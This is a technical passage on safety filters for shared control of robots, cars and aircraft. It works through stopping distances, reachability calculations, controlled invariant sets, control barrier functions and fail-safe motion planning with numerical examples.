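| Condition | Values in the formula | Wall (m) | Approaching person (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level dry floor, exact sensors | As before | 1.31 | 3.03 |
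| Wet floor that halves the braking | b = 1 | 2.41 | 5.71 |
| Downhill ramp of 1 in 20 | b = 1.51, A = 1.49 | 1.74 | 4.02 |
| A quarter more total mass, fixed brake force | b = 1.6 | 1.58 | 3.70 |
| Speed up to 0.2 m/s too low, position up to 0.1 m wrong | v = 2.2, plus 0.1 m | 1.65 | 3.52 |
| Wet ramp with the same sensor errors | b = 0.51, A = 1.49, v = 2.2, plus 0.1 m | 5.74 | 12.79 |

With all the changes in the last row combined, the robot needs 5.7 m in front of the wall, whereas adding up their separate increases would give only about 3.2 m. The ramp takes away about 0.5 m/s² of braking, which is a quarter of the braking on a dry floor but half of that on a wet one. On a wet ramp steeper than about 1 in 10, the robot cannot stop at all. Checking each disturbance separately would miss these combined effects, so the calculation has to include every combination that the site permits.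 If the map shows where the ramps are, the controller can use the larger distances only there.

### When one distance is not enough

A stopping-distance test counts every obstacle within a certain radius as dangerous, whichever way the robot is heading. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives at 4 m/s round a circle with a radius of about 0.32 m. In a one-second control cycle it goes round twice and never gets more than 0.64 m from where it started, yet the formula requires 4 m for that second alone. They therefore also let the robot go ahead if the obstacle is farther from the circle than the obstacle can move before the robot stops. A fixed pillar doesn't move, so a robot circling it may pass at any distance the robot's own width allows.

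This works because the robot's path is a known circle and turning does not weaken its brakes. A car, however, uses the same tire grip for turning and braking. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² on a straight road and is using 6 m/s² to hold a bend has only about 5.3 m/s² left for braking (the square root of 8² − 6²). From 50 km/h, its stopping distance could then rise from 12 m to as much as 18 m. If the driver straightens the wheel to brake harder, the car leaves the bend. Braking can also swing a trailer into the next lane or tip over a tall robot. Whether such a machine can stop depends on its speed, heading, turning rate and position together, and usually nobody can write a formula for the safe combinations, so a computer has to find them.

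### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a small grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates, for every state, how close the machine must come to failure even if the automation always chooses the best command. It starts from a margin g(x), which is negative if the machine has already failed in state x and otherwise measures how far it is from failing. The value V(x) (V is no longer the obstacle's speed) then satisfies the recursion

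V(x) = min{ g(x), max over commands u of V(next state) }.

The margin over the whole future, V(x), is the smaller of the current margin and the best margin achievable from the next step on. A state is safe if V(x) is zero or more. *Safety with Agency*, which uses this recursion for its racing filter, calls the set of all safe states the maximal safe set, because failure is unavoidable from every state outside it.

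A car approaching a wall on a road divided into cells is small enough to calculate by hand. The state is the number of free cells ahead, d, and the speed, v, from 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step the car moves v cells, and then the automation changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1. The margin is g = d, which turns negative once the car has passed the wall. The calculation begins with V = g everywhere and applies the recursion to all states in rounds. With four free cells ahead, the values develop as follows:

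| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

With four free cells ahead, a car at speed 3 moves three cells and has one left, so its value after round 1 is 1. Its best action is to brake, which leaves it with one free cell at speed 2. That state's value after round 1 is 1 − 2 = −1, so in round 2 the value at speed 3 also becomes −1. Round 3 lowers it to −2, and a fourth round changes nothing. With four cells ahead, the car can therefore stop from speeds 1 and 2, but not from speed 3.

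Over the whole grid, the car needs 1, 3 and 6 free cells at speeds 1, 2 and 3, which is v²/2 + v/2. The v²/2 term is the braking distance for b = 1, and the v/2 term arises because the speed can change only between steps, much like the cycle term in the delivery robot's formula. On a straight road, then, the recursion reproduces the stopping distance with more computation. It is useful because it works unchanged when the state also includes heading, sideways slip or the angle of a trailer.

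An operator who pushes against the automation enters as a second choice, made after the automation's:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over the operator's inputs of V(next state) }.

If the operator can add 1 to the speed in each step, full braking and full pushing cancel, as in the previous section. With four cells ahead and speed 1, the value is 3 after round 1, then 2, 1 and 0, and it turns negative only in round 5. A program that stopped after four rounds would label this state safe, although the wall is four steps away and the automation cannot keep the robot from reaching it. Any error in an unfinished calculation is of this dangerous kind, because each round accounts for only one more future step.

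With ever smaller steps, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type, which gives the method its name. Matni and Oishi solve this equation for shared control with a program called the Level Set Toolbox, working backwards in time from the boundary of the forbidden region. For their machine on a straight line, the term that drives the equation is

H = p₁v + k|p₂|,

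where p₁ and p₂ are the slopes of the value in the direction of position and speed. The whole influence of the operator is in k, which takes the net braking strengths from the table in the previous section: 1 if the operator pushes forward, 3 if the operator lets go and 6 if the operator brakes. An engineer can therefore run the same program three times with a different k to obtain the three sets.

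The maximum in the recursion covers every escape, including swerving without stopping. To find only the states from which a stop is possible, an engineer should restrict the maximum to braking commands, combined with any steering. The calculation then considers only courses that end at rest.

The exact solution is the best possible for the modelled machine, because it forbids no state from which a permitted escape exists. However, a computer can obtain it only at the points of a grid and must interpolate between them, so a careful designer moves the boundary inwards by the size of the interpolation error. The greater difficulty is that the computing time and memory required grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 grid points per variable, two variables need 2,500 values and four need about 6 million. Six need 15.6 billion, or some 62 gigabytes at four bytes each, and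 a seventh would raise this to 3 terabytes. *Safety with Agency* puts the practical limit of the best grid methods at six continuous variables. A single car already uses six (two for its position on a plane, and one each for heading, speed, turning rate and steering angle), and a pedestrian in the road would add more.

### Controlled invariant sets for linear models

If the model is linear, a computer can describe the safe states with a list of inequalities instead of a grid. In a linear model the next state is a weighted sum,

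x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ew,

where A, B and E are now fixed tables of weights, u is the command and w is a disturbance from a known bounded set W. Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled invariant sets*, write the condition for a robust controlled invariant set C in these terms: every x in C respects the limits and has a permitted command u for which Ax + Bu + Ew lies in C for every w in W.

The car on the cells is linear, so it can illustrate the classical method. Distance and speed may now take any value. The method starts with all states within the limits (d ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 3), and each round removes the states from which no command leads back into the remaining set. The first round adds the constraint d ≥ v, the second d ≥ 2v − 1, and the third d ≥ 3v − 3. Further rounds change nothing. The resulting straight edges approximate the stopping-distance curve and also show from which states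 between the grid points the car can still stop. At speed 2.5, for instance, it needs 4.5 cells to stop.

The car needed only three rounds, but Anevlavis and colleagues point out that the cutting is not guaranteed to end. Stopping early is unsafe for the same reason as on the grid. According to *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020), the intermediate sets are of little use to a controller because they still contain states from which the machine cannot stay inside. The paper therefore changes the system model and the stopping rule so that the result lies inside the true set.

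A designer can also grow the set from the inside. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) describes a calculation that starts from a single resting point and adds, in each round, the states from which the machine can get back to it in one more step. Every intermediate set is controlled invariant. For a vehicle, the natural start is the set of all states at rest in front of the wall. In the example, the set includes speeds up to 1 after one round, up to 2 after two rounds and up to 3 after three. The designer can end the calculation after any round and still have a set from which a stop is certain, though ending earlier gives a smaller set. This method suits the stopping requirement better than cutting from the outside, because each state it adds has a known way to come to rest.

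Either way, a single round can take a very long time, because it has to add many-sided shapes together. According to *Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy* (2018), this addition belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a generally fast method. The number of corners can also grow very rapidly as variables are added. Fiacchini and Alamir (2017), in *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, avoid the exact addition by using linear programs to check whether one set lies inside another. Linear programs are a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even with thousands of unknowns. For a system with 20 state variables and 10 inputs, they approximated the largest controlled invariant set in less than two seconds. With many more variables than that, a grid with even two points per variable would be too large to store.

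Anevlavis and colleagues avoid the rounds. They consider only command sequences that, after m arbitrary steps, repeat every λ steps. A standard transformation of the model makes its state independent of the starting state after ν steps, so its motion eventually repeats too, and imposing the constraints on ν + m + λ steps ensures they hold forever. Braking to a standstill and staying there is such a sequence, with λ = 1. To allow for disturbances, the method tightens the limits at each step by the most that disturbances could have accumulated by then.

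The result is one list of inequalities on the state and the command sequence together, which a controller can use directly without working out the shape of the set. Longer sequences bring the set as close as desired to the largest possible one if there are no disturbances. With disturbances, the set approaches a bound that may be smaller, so the machine may have to avoid some safe states.

Chaubey and colleagues show how such sets fit into shared control. In their simulated maze, the robot's state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. A single list of inequalities cannot describe the free space around a rectangular obstacle, but a robot outside the rectangle must be on the free side of at least one of its four edges. They therefore calculated one set per edge in advance, 20 for the five rectangles, and the controller selects which edge to use for each obstacle as the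 robot drives.

Switching between the edges of one rectangle is safe, since Anevlavis and colleagues show that the union of controlled invariant sets is itself controlled invariant. But the robot must avoid all five obstacles at once, so it has to stay in the overlap of their safe sets, and the overlap of controlled invariant sets is not always controlled invariant. A command that keeps the robot clear of one obstacle could in principle drive it toward another. Being able to stop largely avoids this problem, because braking along both axes keeps the robot in all of its safe sets when the obstacles are fixed.

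The guarantee covers only the linear model and the disturbances in W. A turning car is not linear, so its designer has to approximate it with a linear model and make W large enough to contain the error. Chaubey and colleagues treated measurement noise, delay and unmodelled motion on a real robot arm as disturbances and found the bounds by experiment. A bound of ±3 mm reduced the clearance on each side of the tool from 6.5 mm to 3.5 mm. Experiments can never show that a bound is large enough, so a designer should add a margin to the largest error measured.

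### Replacing the exact solution with a neural network

*Safety with Agency* uses a neural network trained to estimate safety values for a simulated racing car. The software describes the car with 133 numbers, including its speed, its tyre slip, its distances to the edges of the track, and the position of the nearest opponent, so a grid with just two points per number would have more than 10⁴⁰ entries. The car's margin g is its distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller.

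The network learns a version of the recursion that also includes the command:

Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), max over the next command u′ of Q(next state, u′) }.

Q(x, u) is the smallest margin to expect if the car uses command u now and the best commands afterwards, and V(x) is the largest Q over all commands. The program does not need the car's equations. It drives the car, records each state, command, margin and next state, and adjusts the network until the two sides of the recursion are as close as possible. A second network learns to choose the command with the highest Q and serves as the fallback.

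After each crash, the simulator puts the car back on the track at rest, where there is little to learn about danger. The team therefore had one program accelerate the car and another push it into hazardous positions before the learning began. Training took 12.8 million steps and more than three weeks on one computer with a single graphics card.

The computation required no longer grows exponentially in a predictable way. It depends on how large a network the problem needs and how much driving it takes to visit the states that matter, and nobody can calculate either in advance. *Safety with Agency* cites learned filters that handle tens to hundreds of state variables. Networks clearly scale best of these methods.

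Using a neural network instead of a grid means no longer knowing how large the error can be. On a grid, finer spacing reduces the error. A network can match the recursion in nearly all the states visited in training and still give a positive value to an unvisited state from which a collision is unavoidable. A value that is too high is more harmful than one that is too low, because it lets the car enter such a state, while a low value only takes some freedom from the driver. Training also discounts later margins, so the network learns an equation slightly different from the exact one. The theoretical guarantee in *Safety with Agency* therefore holds only if the learned function is valid. The paper does not try to prove that the function is valid, but offers a low failure rate in tests as empirical evidence.

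A trained network is also hard to adapt. The stopping-distance formula can be adjusted for a wet floor by changing b from 2 to 1, but the racing network has no such parameter. It was trained on one circuit with one model of car, in ideal weather, at a fixed temperature and with tyre wear switched off, and a change in any of these requires new training or at least new tests. The network's value measures whether the car can stay on the track and away from its opponents, not whether it can stop, and the training ended an attempt if the car stood still for too long. This makes sense in a race, but a hospital robot would need a network trained on braking manoeuvres that end at rest.

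Several groups recover a guarantee by treating the learned fallback as a suggestion. *Safety with Agency* lists methods that check the suggestion while the machine is running, for example by calculating every state the machine could reach if it followed it. For a stop, this calculation is short because it only has to cover the 1.15 seconds the delivery robot takes to come to rest. If all the reachable states are free of collisions, the robot can rely on the suggested stop, regardless of how the network produced it. But the check needs a model of the robot with bounds on braking, delay and sensor error, so the engineer can't avoid specifying these by training a network.

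## Correcting the operator's command

Once an engineer has calculated the states from which a stop is still possible, a safety filter can keep the machine within them by changing the operator's command. Filters differ in how early they act and how much of the command they keep. If the machine also blends human and automatic commands, it matters whether the filter acts before or after the blending.

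### Why the check comes after blending

Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar. The operator steers to pass 0.8 m to the left of the pillar's centre, and the automation plans to pass 0.8 m to the right. Either path is safe, because the robot and the pillar need only 0.6 m between their centres. If the blended command gives the operator's input weight λ and the automation's input weight 1 − λ, the robot's path passes 0.8(2λ − 1) m to the left of the pillar's centre. With equal weights the robot drives straight at the pillar, and it collides for every λ between 0.125 and 0.875.

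Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes this failure in a field of obstacles and argues that tuning the weights does not solve it. If the weights are similar, the robot collides. If the automation's weight is much larger, the automation overrides a safe choice by the operator. If the operator's weight is much larger, the operator gets no help. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, adds that it can be very hard to predict when a blend will fail in this way.

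Whether the average of two safe commands is also safe depends on the shape of the set of safe commands. For a car driving straight at a wall, the safe accelerations are all those below some limit, so the average of any two is also safe. Around a pillar, the safe steering commands form two separate groups, left and right, and averaging one from each can steer the car into the pillar. Checking each command before blending would miss this collision. The filter therefore has to check the command that goes to the motors, and no later step, such as smoothing, may change it.

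Trautman proposes to replace the average. His method keeps several possible routes for the operator and several for the automation, and picks the combination with the highest joint probability. At the pillar, the automation also has a slightly worse route on the left, close to the operator's, so the robot goes left. This removes much needless disagreement. But the method can only give an unsafe route a low probability, not forbid it, and the 2015 paper reports no experiments, so the chosen command still needs a hard check.

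*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies the safety check after blending the operator's and automation's commands on a simulated robot arm. The operator sets a target for the gripper with a handheld controller, and the automation proposes its own. The system blends the two, giving the automation less weight the more the targets differ. A solver then looks for joint angles that bring the gripper close to the blended target while keeping every part of the arm clear of obstacles. The check therefore also covers the elbow, whose position neither target specifies. In the paper's trial with ten people, blending without this check tended to cause more collisions than no assistance.

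Even a check in the right place can be too crude. Trautman gives the example of a robot behind a crowd waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming, knows that the way will clear, and steers straight ahead. A safeguard that ignores unsafe inputs leaves the robot following the automation's own plan, which takes it to the edge of the corridor, where the moving crowd traps it. This is a fair criticism of discarding the operator's command, but a filter that selects the nearest safe command would let the robot approach the crowd slowly, stop behind it if necessary, and continue once the way is clear.

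### The last-resort switch

The simplest filter leaves the operator's command unchanged until the machine reaches the edge of the safe set, and then replaces it completely. *Safety with Agency* writes the rule with the safety value V(x) from the previous section:

u = the operator's command if V(x) > 0, and the fallback command otherwise.

In each control cycle, the filter measures the state, looks up V and passes on one of the two commands. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that such switching is a special case of blending, since the blending weight can give one party full control. Because the switch uses only weights of 0 and 1, it cannot produce an average that neither party chose, and so it avoids the collision with the pillar.

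For example, the delivery robot from the previous section drives at 2 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop. While the wall is more than 1 m away, the operator can do anything, including accelerate. At 1 m the robot brakes fully, whatever the operator does.

Taken literally, the rule acts too late on a robot that decides only ten times a second. If the wall is 1.05 m away and the operator commands full acceleration, V is still positive, so the rule allows the command. One cycle later, the robot can no longer stop in time. The designer has to either make the rule intervene earlier, by the most stopping margin the robot can lose in one cycle (0.31 m for this robot at this speed), or check the next state instead of the current one.

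No other filter gives the operator more freedom within the safe set, and the designer needs only V and a fallback. But the command changes abruptly at the edge of the set. The fallback ignores what the operator is doing, so the car may suddenly steer right when the driver is already steering left around an obstacle. The command can also jump back and forth if the measured value fluctuates around the threshold.

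### The control barrier function

A control barrier function h is a function of the state that is zero or more on the safe set. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero. For a machine that moves continuously, the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 0.5 per second, the machine may use up its margin at a rate of at most half the remaining margin per second. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the operator's, usually by minimising the squared difference.

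For a robot driving straight at a wall, a suitable function is the distance left over after a full stop:

h = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the braking deceleration. With d = 3 m, v = 2 m/s and b = 2 m/s², the robot needs 1 m to stop and h is 2 m.

The next step is to find how h changes when the robot accelerates at a (a negative a means braking). The distance d shrinks at the rate v. The stopping distance v²/(2b) grows at the rate va/b. Together, h changes at the rate −v − va/b, and the condition becomes

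−v − va/b ≥ −αh, or a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

In the example, α = 0.5 gives a ≤ 2(0.5 × 2/2 − 1) = −1 m/s², so the robot already has to brake at half strength three metres from the wall. With α = 2, the limit is +2 m/s², which is more than the motor can deliver, so the filter does not change the operator's command.

At h = 0 the term with α disappears and the limit is a ≤ −b. The robot must therefore brake fully at the edge of the safe set whatever the value of α, which affects only how the robot approaches that edge. As long as h is zero or more, the limit cannot fall below −b, so full braking always satisfies it. Meeting the limit also keeps h from becoming negative, so a safe command now guarantees one at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility.

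Suppose the operator starts 5 m from the wall and keeps asking for 2 m/s. The table shows the robot's motion for the two values of α and for an ideal last-resort switch without delay.

| Filter | Distance at which it begins to act | Hardest braking | Time from 5 m to 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, α = 0.5 per second | 5 m | 0.6 m/s² | 4.2 s |
| Barrier, α = 2 per second | 2 m | 1.5 m/s² | 2.4 s |
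| Last-resort switch | 1 m | 2.0 m/s² | 2.3 s |

The gentle setting makes the approach take almost twice as long. Near the wall, the speed falls to roughly α times the remaining distance, which would annoy a wheelchair user who wants to pull up to a table. With α = 2, the robot takes only a tenth of a second longer than with the switch, and its hardest braking is a quarter weaker.

Early braking also leaves a reserve of braking capacity. If a heavy load reduces the robot's maximum deceleration to 1.6 m/s², the robot with the last-resort switch hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. With α = 2, the same approach never requires more than 1.5 m/s², so the robot still stops in time. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes 2 m/s². An operator who accelerates towards the wall can also use up the reserve.

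*Safety with Agency* measured the same trade-off with drivers in a racing simulator. A barrier filter, which corrects early, intervened more often than a last-resort switch (30.3 per cent of the driving time against 19.7 per cent) but less forcefully, with an average correction size of 0.184 against 0.305. The size combines the changes to steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1.

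The function h limits how permissive a barrier filter can be. For a wall, the formula covers every state from which the robot can stop, but for a complicated vehicle, a hand-designed h usually covers a smaller set and rules out some safe states. When a machine can both steer and brake, the designer also has to decide how to measure which safe command is closest to the operator's. If the measure gives little weight to changes in steering, the filter will tend to swerve where the operator might have preferred to slow down.

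### One-step optimisation and the choice of side

Chaubey and colleagues do without a rate limit. Their filter chooses the command u closest to the operator's for which the next state stays in a safe set calculated in advance:

Ax + Bu + Ew ∈ S for every disturbance w in W,

where S is a robust controlled invariant set (∈ means "lies in"). Looking one step ahead is enough, because the long-term reasoning is already in the set.

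This rule intervenes late but keeps as much of the command as it can. Suppose the delivery robot is 1.25 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and the operator asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s². A filter that checks the exact stopping distance after one 0.1-second cycle reduces this to about 0.47 m/s², the largest acceleration it can allow. In the same state, the barrier with α = 2 would require braking at 1.5 m/s², and a last-resort switch with its threshold at 0.31 m would brake fully.

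A rectangular obstacle has one invariant set for each edge, and the robot has to stay in at least one of them. Chaubey and colleagues let the solver choose among them with a variable p for each edge that can only be 0 or 1. If C x ≤ c is the list of inequalities for an edge's set, the solver has to satisfy

C x⁺ − c ≤ M p,

where x⁺ is the next state and M is a very large number. With p = 0 the list applies in full. With p = 1 the right-hand side is so large that the list no longer restricts anything. A further constraint requires at least one p to be 0 for each obstacle, so for a rectangle the four values of p may add up to at most 3. The solver picks the values of p together with the command, and so finds the choice of edges that changes the operator's command least.

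The solver chooses a set again at every step, so the operator can change sides. The operator still has to choose a side and steer the robot around the obstacle. A robot directly in front of a rectangle is on the free side of only the front edge, so if the operator pushes straight ahead, the robot stops in front of the rectangle. If the operator pushes diagonally, the filter limits the forward motion and leaves the sideways motion alone, so the robot slides along the front until it has passed the corner. The solver can then switch to the set for the side edge and let the robot move forward.

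In the worst case, each additional 0-or-1 variable doubles the number of combinations the solver must check. The simulated maze with five rectangles has 20 of these variables, which gives about a million combinations. The solver took 1.81 milliseconds per step on average, and the filter ran 50 times a second, which allows 20 milliseconds per step. Some steps can take longer than the average, so a real machine needs a braking command ready in case the solver finishes late.

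The matrices that Chaubey and colleagues publish for the solver predict the next state without the disturbance w. A designer who copies the method for a machine with disturbances has to tighten the limits of S by the largest shift that w can cause in one step. Otherwise, the real next state may lie just outside S.

### A barrier that needs no model of the vehicle

The barrier filter and the one-step optimisation both have to predict what a command will do to the machine, which requires its equations of motion. The racing simulator in *Safety with Agency* does not disclose its equations. The filter therefore uses the learned function Q(x, u) from the previous section, which estimates the smallest margin to expect after command u. The condition is

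Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x),

where γ, from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much of the value V(x) must remain after one step. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter again picks the one closest to the driver's. It can test a command by evaluating the network, without calculating where the car will be.

For example, the car on a road of cells from the previous section has value V = 3 when it has four free cells ahead and moves at speed 1. The table lists the exact Q for each command and whether the command passes.

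| Command | Q | γ = 0 (Q must be at least 0) | γ = 0.5 (at least 1.5) | γ = 0.8 (at least 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake to speed 0 | 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Keep speed 1 | 2 | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| Speed up to 2 | 0 | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |

With γ = 0, the filter requires only that the next state be safe, as in the one-step optimisation. Larger values of γ make the filter act earlier. In barrier-function terms, γ equals 1 − α, with α now defined per step.

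If V is zero or more, the filter keeps the car safe. At least one command passes, because the best command has Q = V, and V ≥ γV. Any command that passes has a Q of at least γV, and Q never exceeds the value of the next state, so the next state's value is also zero or more and the same argument applies there. *Safety with Agency* states that some command passes in every state, but this holds only where V is zero or more. At speed 3 with four free cells, for example, V is −2, so with γ = 0.5 a command would need a Q of at least −1 to pass, and no command reaches that.

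The proof applies to the exact Q, but the filter uses a network's estimate, and a single error in the wrong state can break the guarantee. Suppose the car is moving at speed 2 with three free cells ahead, so it can stop in time only if it brakes now. Keeping its speed has an exact Q of −2, but if the network estimates +0.5, the filter passes the command. One step later the car has one free cell ahead at speed 2, and it will collide even if the network estimates that state correctly. The filter can therefore do without information about the vehicle at run time only if the network learned it correctly in training.

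The training also deliberately treated the other cars as part of the surroundings, not as adversaries, because a car that always expected its opponent to swerve into it could never drive alongside to overtake. *Safety with Agency* therefore does not claim absolute protection against collisions. The designer of a wheelchair for use among pedestrians would have to make the same choice between a usable machine and protection against the worst behaviour of others.

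### When no permitted command exists

All these proofs assume that the machine starts inside its safe set. If a door opens 0.6 m in front of the delivery robot while it drives at 2 m/s, the margin h is −0.4 m, so the robot is outside that set. With α = 2, the barrier condition then requires braking at 2.8 m/s², but the brakes can supply only 2 m/s², so no permitted command satisfies the condition. The same can happen after a disturbance larger than the model allows, or between two obstacles whose safe sets only partly overlap.

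The solver then reports that the problem has no solution, and the designer must have decided in advance what the robot does next. Passing on the operator's command or repeating the previous one could make the collision worse. The fallback stop is the reasonable choice, because with full braking the robot hits the door at about 1.3 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

Chaubey and colleagues note that barrier filters often use a *slack variable*, an amount by which the solver may break the constraint. This lets the solver return a command even when none satisfies the original constraint. For the robot, the condition becomes a ≤ b(αh/v − 1) + s, where s ≥ 0 is the slack, and the solver minimises the squared change to the operator's command plus a penalty ρs².

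This always has a solution, but it also weakens the constraint when the strict version could be met. Suppose the robot is exactly at h = 0 and the operator asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s². Full braking at 2 m/s² is available and necessary. The solver, however, weighs the penalty against the distance from the operator's command and finds

a = (1 − 2ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The robot brakes at 0.5 m/s² with ρ = 1, at 1.73 m/s² with ρ = 10 and at 1.97 m/s² with ρ = 100. It never quite reaches 2 m/s², so it leaves the safe set unnecessarily. A penalty proportional to s instead of s² avoids this if it is large enough (here, at least 6 per unit of s). A designer can also solve the strict problem first and allow slack only if that fails. Either way, the software should record every use of slack, because the proof does not cover those moments.

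Guler and colleagues compared a hard constraint with a penalty by giving one version of their solver a barrier constraint and another a cost that rises near obstacles. Both versions followed the same paths automatically, 40 times each. In a scene with a narrow shelf, where the given path cut slightly into the frame, the arm made 16.8 contacts per run with the barrier, 19.3 with the penalty, and 44.1 without any obstacle avoidance. Among slowly moving obstacles, the barrier version made slightly more contacts than the penalty version (2.05 against 1.55), with wide variation between runs. In both scenes, contacts were shorter and shallower with the barrier than with the penalty.

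A hard constraint in the program did not prevent all contact, even in simulation. Guler and colleagues attribute the remaining contact to the arm's movement in discrete steps and to the solver, which approximates curved constraints with straight ones and satisfies them only within a tolerance. Their barrier also does not account for how fast obstacles move. Their h is the clearance minus a fixed margin, with no term for stopping distance, because the solver sets the arm's position directly. That margin would not be enough to guarantee a safe stop for a heavy arm moving at speed.

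### When the automation is wrong

A filter needs accurate state information to correct commands properly. If the robot's distance sensor is stuck at 5 m, the filter passes commands that lead into the wall. If the reading is stuck at 0.5 m, the robot brakes each time the operator tries to drive off. The second fault is mostly a nuisance on the ground, but repeated false corrections in the air contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Those accidents led Uzun and Yildiz to limit the assistance itself.

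Their work addresses a weakness in systems that adjust the automation's authority during operation. Such a system may, for instance, limit the pilot's workload and allow only assistance that stays within those limits. But if it calculates the limits from the aircraft's current motion, faulty assistance shifts them by changing that motion. The system can then accept more and more of the faulty command, a problem they call safety drift.

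Uzun and Yildiz prevent it with a second, simulated aircraft. When the assistance is switched on, the simulation starts from the same state and then runs with a model of the pilot and no assistance. The filter takes its workload limits from this simulation, where workload means the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. A further barrier keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one:

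h = η² − eᵀWe ≥ 0,

where e is the difference between the two states, W is a table of weights calculated from the model, and η sets how far apart they may drift. The filter then chooses the assistance closest to what the automation proposed. Zero assistance always satisfies every limit, so the problem always has a solution.

In a simulation of an F-16 following a pitch command, an assistance command that drifted, froze, was reversed or was amplified 35-fold increased the tracking error by 8 to 77 per cent compared with the pilot alone. With the filter, the error stayed within 14 per cent of the pilot's own. The filter also made healthy assistance less useful, reducing the error by only 13 per cent instead of 30. It was active for more than half the time even when the assistance was healthy.

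The simulated faults affect the automation's proposed command, but the filter still receives the aircraft's true state. The results therefore do not show what happens when a broken sensor also gives the filter wrong data. The method also needs a good model of the pilot and of what the pilot is trying to do.

When a sensor fault may have made the automation on a wheelchair or delivery robot unreliable, reducing the assistance to zero is unsafe, because it removes the filter that guarantees a stop and the operator may be about to cause a collision. Leaving the filter on may block every attempt to move. A second, independent sensor can at least reveal that the readings disagree. The machine can then make one controlled stop and stay there until someone has checked it, provided it can wait there safely.

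## Planning motion so that every plan ends in a possible stop

A safety filter that looks up a safe set calculated in advance suits a building, where the walls don't move. On a road, the safe set changes whenever another car moves, and engineers cannot calculate it in advance for every arrangement of traffic. A motion planner instead plans a course for the next few seconds while the vehicle is driving. If the vehicle must always be able to stop, the planner has to find a stop for each course and check it before the vehicle starts following that course.

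### The planning cycle

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe such a planner for automated cars. Adapted to shared control, its cycle has five steps, which the automation repeats several times a second:

1. Predict every place that other road users could occupy at each moment of the next few seconds.
2. Plan a short stretch of motion that follows the operator's wish.
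3. Attach a fallback stop to the end of that stretch.
4. Verify that neither the stretch nor the stop touches any place found in step 1.
5. Commit to the new plan only if both parts pass. Otherwise keep following the old plan, including its stop.

In Pek and Althoff's car, an ordinary planner supplies the motion in step 2 and considers only what other drivers will most likely do. The verification then checks this motion against everything those drivers could legally do. It can check a motion from any source, so an engineer can also generate the motion from an operator's command, for instance by projecting the current steering and speed a few seconds ahead. On a test car, Pek and Althoff also fed the method random steering and acceleration inputs.

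A plan several seconds long will often fail this test because the area others could reach grows quickly, but its first part may still be safe. Pek and Althoff calculate the *time to react*, the last moment along the planned motion at which a safe way out is still certain to exist. They cut the motion there and attach the fallback, so the car leaves the planned motion as late as it safely can.

*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calculates the preferred plan and the fallback together and requires them to begin with the same motion. The car's next command is then the same under both plans, so the car can choose between them later, when it has seen more.

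### Three cycles in a corridor

The delivery robot from the earlier sections drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 second and 1 m to stop. Suppose it replans every half second and the remote operator keeps asking for 2 m/s. A person stands 6.4 m ahead of the robot's starting point and could walk towards it at up to 1.5 m/s. The robot must come to rest before the person can reach it.

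In each cycle, the planner calculates a new plan using the person's position at the start of the cycle. The plan takes effect at the end of the cycle. It follows the operator's wish for half a second and then brakes fully.

| Time | What the robot does | New plan under test | Where the robot would stop | Nearest point the person could reach by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | Drives from 0 to 1 m | Keep 2 m/s until 1.0 s, then brake | 3.0 m, at 2.0 s | 3.4 m | Verified |
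| 0.5 to 1.0 s | Drives from 1 to 2 m | Keep 2 m/s until 1.5 s, then brake | 4.0 m, at 2.5 s | 3.4 m | Rejected |
| 1.0 to 1.5 s | Brakes from 2 to 2.75 m | Speed up at 1 m/s² until 2.0 s, then brake | 3.9 m, at 2.75 s | 4.5 m | Verified |

In the second cycle the person has not moved but might start walking, so the planner has no new plan at 1.0 s. The robot begins the stop planned in the first cycle, which would bring it to rest at 3 m. By then the person has started to walk away and is 7.15 m from the robot's starting point, so the third plan passes while the robot is braking. At 1.5 s the robot speeds up again from 1 m/s, and the operator notices only a brief hesitation.

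Cutting the rejected plan at its time to react would have shortened the hesitation. The robot could have kept its speed until 1.3 s and still stopped in time, so it would have braked for only 0.2 s before the third plan took over.

### Why the cycle stays safe, and what it assumes

Pek and Althoff sketch a proof by induction that in every cycle the vehicle has a verified plan that ends in a state where it can safely remain.

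The vehicle starts at rest, and staying at rest is a plan that ends in a stop. During each cycle, the planner tries to verify a new plan that also ends in a stop. If it succeeds, the vehicle has the new plan for the next cycle. If it fails, the vehicle still has the rest of the old plan, including the stop at its end. Therefore, in every cycle, the vehicle has a plan that ends in a stop.

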